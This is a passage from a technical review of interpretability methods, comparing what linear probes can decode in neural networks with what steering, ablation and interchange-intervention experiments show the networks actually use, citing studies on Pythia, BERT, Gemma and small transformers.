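Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested whether a probe's direction gains influence over the output as a model learns. The experiment covered six Pythia language models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training. Xun compared steering along the probe's direction with steering along random directions:

z = (effect − average random effect) / standard deviation of random effects

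The effect is the change in the model's score for the right answer minus its highest score for any other token.

Probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from step 1,000 in every model, with AUROCs of at least 0.99. The models' own answers improved much later. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.52 at the first stage to 0.91 at the last. Steering had no clear effect (z between −2 and 2) in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. It pushed the answer the wrong way in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and the right way in one, at step 8,000 in the largest model. By chance, about two of the 48 z values would fall outside the range from −2 to 2.

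There is good evidence that the variable becomes readable before it shows up in the answers. But the results don't fully support the paper's subtitle, *Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal*, because steering still had no detectable effect at the end of training. The variable may also be easy to read from the wording of the prompts, and comparing the results with those from an untrained network would help to check this.

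Xun argues that adding the probe's direction is the most direct test possible. But a probe's weights can differ from the direction in which a variable moves the activations, so later layers may respond to a different edit instead. The size of the edit is also a problem, because the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction in the largest model grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. An edit of length 1 was therefore about 26 times the typical size at first and less than half of it at the end. Xun found flat responses at other edit strengths too, which partly answers this objection. A replication on two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results, and Xun rates it as weak evidence.

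### When removal and steering disagree

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave language models yes-or-no questions about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. In each of eight models, a linear probe was at least 96.9% accurate at recovering the answer that the prompt supported. The models themselves answered correctly only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

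To test whether the models used this information, Ding and Zhang took pairs of prompts that swapped cause and effect and found the main direction in which their activations differed. Removing this direction from a late layer of Qwen2.5-7B erased 96% of the difference between the model's output probabilities for the paired prompts, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But changing the value along the same direction shifted accuracy by at most 2.5 points, whereas replacing the entire activation list with one from another prompt corrected 57% of the model's wrong answers.

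These results are compatible. The removal test measured output probabilities on 30 pairs that agreed with common sense, while the steering test counted correct answers on questions that contradicted it. Probabilities can shift without changing which answer is most likely. The removed direction also may not have been mainly about the answer, since LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe can read about the labels, erased only 22% of the difference. Much of the 96% may instead have come from something else that differed within the pairs, such as which event the question presented as the cause.

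### Matching brackets

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies two-layer transformers trained on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), a task where the relevant variables are known exactly. After "([{", three brackets are open, so the depth is 3. The most recently opened one, "{", is the stack top, so the next closing bracket must be "}". The distance between two brackets is the number of links between them in the tree formed by the nesting.

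Probes could read the stack top perfectly and depth fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth. They could read distance only weakly, with a correlation of 0.35 and a larger squared error than always guessing the average would give.

Sharma and colleagues then measured long-distance accuracy, which is how often the network chooses the right closing bracket when the opening one is at least ten positions back. Removing the depth direction did not change this accuracy. In one network, which had 64-dimensional activations, removing the probe's distance directions reduced it less than removing the same number of random directions.

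| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, distance directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Masking attention from the closing position to the true stack top lowered accuracy by 0.967, while masking a random attention link lowered it by only 0.014. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network depends on this link and does not need the depth and distance directions in the residual stream.

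The masking result is convincing, but the removal results are less so. Removing the stack-top direction from the residual stream reduced accuracy far less than masking attention did, even though the network plainly needs the stack top. This amounts to a failed positive control, because the removal method largely missed a variable that the network uses.

This may be because the edit was made where the probes read, at the output of the last layer, after attention has already located the matching bracket. Sharma and colleagues also removed the probe's directions from the query and key vectors that attention compares, and attention to the stack top fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They infer that attention probably does use the decoded geometry. Because the edits removed 8 to 32 of the 64 dimensions, comparing these drops with those from removing random directions would show whether the probe's directions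 matter more than others.

Long-distance accuracy could also easily miss a use of depth, because it depends on predicting the right kind of closing bracket. Depth indicates whether the network has reached the maximum and must close a bracket, but not which kind to close.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked which parts of a probe's direction affect a model's answers. Their probe distinguished true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer deceptively. They split the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. These directions are called features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ, the probe's output is approximately

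wᵀh ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (wᵀdᵢ)

They ranked the 16,384 features by the size of wᵀdᵢ, which measures alignment with the probe. They also ranked them by how strongly a small change in fᵢ would affect the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The model always answered "True" or "False", so the edits had not made its output incoherent. The gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower on statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used to choose the features. There, removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random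 ones.

Almost all the flips went from "True" to "False". In one test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers in that direction and only four in the other. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to a loss of evidence for "True", but a general bias towards answering "False" would produce much the same pattern.

When Tiwari and colleagues removed the whole probe direction, 18.1% of answers flipped, so the direction does affect the output. Sixteen shared features changed the probe's reading by only about 5% yet flipped 12% of answers, while the 16 features best aligned with the probe changed its reading by 16% and flipped about 6%. Much of the shared features' influence must therefore come from parts of them that the probe doesn't read, which casts doubt on the paper's claim that these features localise the direction's effect. The experiment covers one layer of one model,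 but it shows that a feature's alignment with a probe is a poor guide to its effect on the answers.

### Backup pathways and incomplete removal

When a removal has no effect, the network may have another way to produce the same output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer from a language model caused another to partly compensate by increasing its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example of how to measure this compensation. If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, other components have made up the remaining 0.3.

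The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were active all along. They studied one or two neurons that carry much of a model's verdict on whether a statement is true, and varied those neurons' signal on a scale λ. At λ = 1 the signal has its natural value, at −1 it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite truth, and at 0 it is halfway between. They found that a later component's contribution to the verdict follows a straight line:

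E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own = 0 and γ = −2. The component then lowers the verdict's score by 2 in the normal network and contributes nothing when λ = 0. Its contribution rises by 2 only because the signal it counteracted is gone, but someone who compared just these two cases might call it a backup.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components in four language models. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at values between them. The proportions may not hold for networks in general, because all 81 components had output weights linked to words for truth or falsity.

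A component that opposes the signal makes the effect of a removal smaller, but it hides the effect completely only if it cancels the signal exactly. A separate route for the same information can more easily hide the whole effect. Sharma and colleagues trained four copies of a small transformer to match verbs to their subjects and found such a route in one of them. In the other three, masking the attention link from subject to verb in the upper layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also sent information about the subject through the lower layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they masked the link in both layers.

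Incomplete removal can have the same result. INLP removes only what linear probes can read, and later layers may rebuild the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed broad parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. So before concluding that a network doesn't use a property, researchers should check whether probes can read it again in later layers.

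### Activations the network never produces

An edit can change the output for reasons unrelated to how the network normally works. For example, setting an activation to zero can move it far outside its usual range. Suppose a neuron's value is 4 for one kind of statement and 6 for the other. Zero is then five times as far from the midpoint of 5 as either natural value. Ahmad and colleagues therefore treat each ablation as an edit of unknown size, and claim that their straight-line rule holds only for λ between −1 and 1.

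Combining coordinates from natural activations can also produce an unnatural one. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of activations that fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc at a distance of √2r from the centre. The researchers found that three common kinds of intervention all move activations away from their natural distribution.

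Adding a vector v to the activations is harmless if it changes nothing later in the network, as when the next weight matrix W gives Wv = 0, but it is misleading if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an edit can make a model behave as if a feature had changed by activating such a dormant pathway.

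An intervention can change a network's output even when the network ignores the property being tested. Suppose that two activations are always (z, 0) before any intervention, and that the output depends only on the second one. The network then ignores z. But if a researcher adds (1, 1) to change z from −1 to 0, the second activation also rises from 0 to 1, and the output changes. The usual checks would not catch the error, because the output is coherent and moves as predicted. An ordinary regularised probe would not give this direction, because it would put no weight on an activation that never varies. The risk is greater for directions that researchers choose by their effect on the output.

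Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping edits within the natural range of the activations and by measuring how far the edited activations are from natural ones. Grant and colleagues also trained an intervention with an extra penalty for leaving the natural distribution. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate.

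### Predicting behaviour trial by trial

Neuroscientists can rarely edit a chosen pattern in a human brain, so they often compare what a decoder reads with what the person does. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher made this comparison in the shape-classification experiment described earlier (*Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, 2007). Only the pattern in the lateral occipital cortex was stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones.

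*Enhanced neural plasticity in monkey TE compared to TEO during learning* describes a similar test on two areas of the monkey temporal lobe, TE and TEO. The experimenters trained a decoder on clear images that the monkeys had classified correctly, then tested it on ambiguous ones. In TE, the decoder identified the category more accurately when the monkey was right than when it was wrong. The results for TEO differed between the two monkeys.

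A lapse of attention could weaken both the pattern and the performance without one causing the other. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* adds that the decoder combines signals from the whole lateral occipital cortex, which no known receiver may be able to do. It suggests testing whether a particular kind of activity in one area drives activity in the next. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues tested this in two visual areas, V1 and V4. They found that signals travel from V1 to V4 at high frequencies and back at lower ones, and that inducing high-frequency activity in V1 increased activity in V4.

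The trial-by-trial test is weaker for artificial networks, because repeating an input adds no information. Researchers can compare only different inputs, and some inputs are harder than others for both the probe and the network. The comparison is still an easy check to make before an intervention. For example, Ding and Zhang's probe read the right answer on almost every question, including those the models got wrong, so its readings did not predict the models' answers.

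### Information that is used but missed

A network can use information that a linear probe cannot read, so Elazar and colleagues go too far when they write that a model cannot use information if a probe does no better than chance. If a network had to report the colour of an Othello disc but stored ownership and turn as separate directions, linear probes would miss the colour even though the next layer could work it out. INLP would find nothing to remove, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network did not use colour information at this layer.

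A milder version of this mismatch occurs in BERT. Removing part-of-speech information around layer 3 did some of the greatest damage to BERT's ability to guess masked words, but probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. Someone who used probe accuracy to choose which layers to study would have missed layer 3.

The face patches are a less certain example. fMRI decoding there missed information about identity that single neurons carried, but recording from those neurons doesn't show that other areas use their responses. Researchers don't need a probe to test whether an artificial network uses information. Sharma and colleagues, for example, masked individual attention links.

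## Matching a network to an algorithm by swapping activations

Steering or removing a direction tests whether a network uses one variable. Causal abstraction is a mathematical framework for testing a larger hypothesis, that the network carries out a particular algorithm with several variables and a rule for computing each one. The test requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and the result can depend on which maps the researcher allows, much as a probe's score depends on which mappings it may use.

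### Swapping an intermediate sum

A network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, might first compute S = x + y and then S + z. To test whether it uses this algorithm, a researcher must propose which part of the activations holds S. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input (the source), records the values of that part, and inserts them into a run on another input (the base).

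If the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 6, 3, 5, the network should now add the source's S (6 + 3 = 9) to the base's z (3) and output 12. A rival algorithm computes T = y + z first and then x + T, so swapping T should give 1 + 8 = 9. The swaps can distinguish the two algorithms, which the network's accuracy cannot do because both give the right total on ordinary inputs. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

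The result also depends on the map. Suppose that one layer has two activations,

h₁ = S + z

h₂ = S − z

and that the network outputs h₁. The activations are (6, 0) for the base and (14, 4) for the source. Swapping h₁ gives an output of 14, and swapping h₂ leaves it at 6. A researcher who considered only individual activations would reject the algorithm. But (h₁ + h₂)/2 equals S and (h₁ − h₂)/2 equals z. Swapping only the first of these combinations changes the activations to (12, 6), and the output is 12, as predicted.

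The rival algorithm fails at this layer no matter which map we use. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 produce the same activations there but have different values of T, so the layer does not contain T.

### Learning the map

Early applications of causal abstraction matched each variable to its own group of neurons and tried many groupings. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activations and gives each variable some of the rotated coordinates. For one variable, the swap is

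h′ = h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base)

where the columns of U are the perpendicular, length-one directions that the rotation assigns to the variable. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher has to choose the number of directions, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this too.

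Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They compared three algorithms, which differ in what they compute before the final answer. With 16 neurons in each layer, the best rotations they found had these IIAs, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
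|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether the left pair matches | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Which object comes first | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Maps that used individual neurons reached at most 73% for the first algorithm, so rotating the activations revealed structure that those maps missed. The scores come from the same data used to train the rotations, which would normally be a serious weakness. But the rotations trained for the third algorithm could have overfit in the same way, and their scores stayed near 50%.

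A perfect score can still be misleading about what a network stores. Geiger and colleagues studied a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" instead of "car". DAS found a perfect match between BERT and an algorithm with a variable for whether one word entails the other. A second rotation split that variable's directions into separate parts for the two words, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. BERT apparently stored both words there rather than the relation between them. In the network that compared pairs, the directions for "the left pair matches" did not split this way.

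The same thing can happen with addition. Suppose a network stores x, y and z as separate activations and adds them all at once at the output. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the base's activations from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3), which add up to 12, as the algorithm with S predicts. Swapping along (0, 1, 1)/√2 changes them to (1, 3.5, 4.5), which add up to 9, as the algorithm with T predicts. The network passes both tests perfectly, although it never adds two of the numbers before adding the third.

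### What happens when any map is allowed

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, swaps can match a network to any algorithm for its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
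- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof uses the fact that the activations identify the input. A complicated enough map can therefore compute the variable's value and put it in one coordinate, while the other coordinates keep everything else. After a swap, the inverse of the map can compute the answer that the algorithm would give and produce activations that make the network output it. The network doesn't have to compute the variable at all. The theorem doesn't apply to the two-activation network that adds numbers because that network breaks the second assumption, which is why no map could match the algorithm with T to it.

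Sutter and colleagues describe this construction as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem does not show that training would find such a map. They therefore trained nonlinear maps on real networks. On the task with two pairs of objects, the IIA of linear maps fell in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but nonlinear maps had nearly perfect IIA in every layer. Nonlinear maps reached over 80% IIA even on a randomly initialised network, to which the theorem does not apply because the network cannot do the task.

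The experiments on language models used sentences like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Anna". The algorithm under test has one yes-or-no variable for the order of the names. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% throughout training. That map's score on the trained model is therefore not evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

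The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model, the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training, as one would hope. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the maps may have supplied part of the solution. Geiger and colleagues had seen a milder version of this problem when DAS could not raise the IIA of small random networks but could raise it when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Allowing only linear maps also assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly, so a match may fail only because this assumption is wrong. Sutter and colleagues recommend the restriction when there is reason to believe the assumption, and otherwise see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers who used probes had the same difficulty with probe capacity.

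Another reply is to require the map to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its IIA was low. This check is useful, but the new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in the right way. An ordinary split between training and test data is not enough, because the perfect scores on random networks also came from held-out sentences.

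### The dispute over dormant directions

Even a swap along a single direction can mislead. Makelov and colleagues explain how with a network that copies a number x to its output through three activations:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first activation varies with x but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only h₃ carries x to the output. Suppose we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no h₃ component, with x = 1 in the base and x = 5 in the source. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, the same as if we had replaced h₃ with its source value. The swap produces this output because it uses the difference in the disconnected activation between the two inputs to change the dormant one, which then affects the output.

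The hidden layer of a transformer's MLP has many disconnected dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the order of the names in sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream after that layer. The middle column below gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name, where 100% would remove the preference entirely.

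| Part swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's. The first row may be the best evidence that the MLP result is spurious, because swapping the whole layer should have had some of the predicted effect if the MLP normally transmitted the order of the names.

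Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations usually vary in disconnected directions too, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part. For example, when they test h₃, the activation that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, by removing its disconnected part, h₃ keeps only 20% of its effect.

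The general point is sound, but the 20% comes from not rescaling the remaining vector to length one, which a swap along a direction requires. After rescaling, the vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5 and keeps the whole effect. The supposedly illusory direction also keeps the whole effect, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same vector. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this small network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction take the role of h₃. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

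Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the experiments. They read an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find the variable. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment on factual recall, which fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to return the source's answer, so it would probably fail on other facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, they got IIAs of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the two groups largely agree on where the variable is.

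### Joining two unrelated directions

In response, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends the worry to directions that are neither disconnected nor dormant. A map creates a parasite feature when it joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can do this if the inputs are far enough apart along the first direction. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter assumptions.

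A small example shows why linear maps make this easier. Let the activations be (g, n), where g is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and the network writes a plural verb when n is positive. Every subject is singular, with n = −1. Gender has no effect on the verb. But an invertible linear map can read the difference between two inputs along one direction and write it along another:

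h′ = h_base + v wᵀ(h_source − h_base), with wᵀv = 1

If the swap reads along w = (1, 0) and writes along v = (1, 1), swapping from a feminine source into a masculine base changes (−1, −1) to (1, 1) and makes the verb plural, so gender appears to control the verb's number. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. Along (1, 1)/√2, the swap gives (0, 0), which is on the boundary between singular and plural, so a rotation would need a larger difference in g to make the verb plural.

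Sutter and colleagues found a feature of this kind in Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. This result is harmless in itself, because no linguist would propose that gender controls verb number. Their other case, two-digit addition, is more worrying. A published benchmark had suggested that language models might add such numbers with a variable for carrying the one. Searches using rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but with the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues found directions along which swaps changed the tens digit as predicted.

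To see what those directions did, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the plane they span and recorded the model's answers. Sums with a carry differed from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answers changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Removing the carry plane left the model's accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and about the same after removing random planes. The model can evidently add without these directions, although it could have compensated for their loss, and it may represent the carry elsewhere.

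### Many explanations for one network

The swaps can also support several explanations at once. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check almost every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They took two algorithms that build this function from simpler logic gates and searched the network for groups of neurons that matched the gates with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm.

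They also worked in the other direction, first finding parts of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreting those parts' neurons as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

Exclusive-or has only four distinct inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Nobody knows whether large language models have as many competing explanations, because nobody can enumerate them.

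Theoretical work from 2026 treats this as a general feature of the framework. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the maps between a given network and a given algorithm are not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when a network and an algorithm agree exactly under corresponding interventions, determining where the network represents each variable requires an additional alignment between variables and parts of the network.

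Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that having several explanations may be acceptable if the purpose is to predict or control the network. But it is a problem for anyone who claims to have found the algorithm the network uses.

### Restricting the explanations or asking more questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why incompatible explanations can fit equally well. One is underspecification, in which the evidence is too weak to distinguish among the explanations a researcher allows. For example, many different probes may fit the same activations. The remedy is to allow fewer explanations by limiting their capacity or penalising complexity. The other is overdetermination, in which the network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Allowing fewer explanations could then hide a real mechanism, so the remedy is to test the network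 further, usually with more targeted interventions.

The paper associates underspecification mainly with probes and overdetermination mainly with causal methods, but the division isn't strict. Using a nonlinear map to match an algorithm to a random network is a causal experiment, and the most direct remedy is a simpler map. Sharma and colleagues had to mask two routes for information about a verb's subject in a transformer, which is a case of overdetermination.

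More targeted swaps can also distinguish the two networks that add three numbers, both of which pass the test for S. If the researcher swaps x alone, the network with three separate activations correctly outputs 6 + 2 + 3 = 11. No map can make the two-activation network do this for every pair of inputs, because that network has already added x and y by that layer.

Adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that pass every test. Simplicity can't always single out one of those that remain, because two equally simple explanations can be mirror images of each other. In that case, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the remaining explanations instead of picking one.
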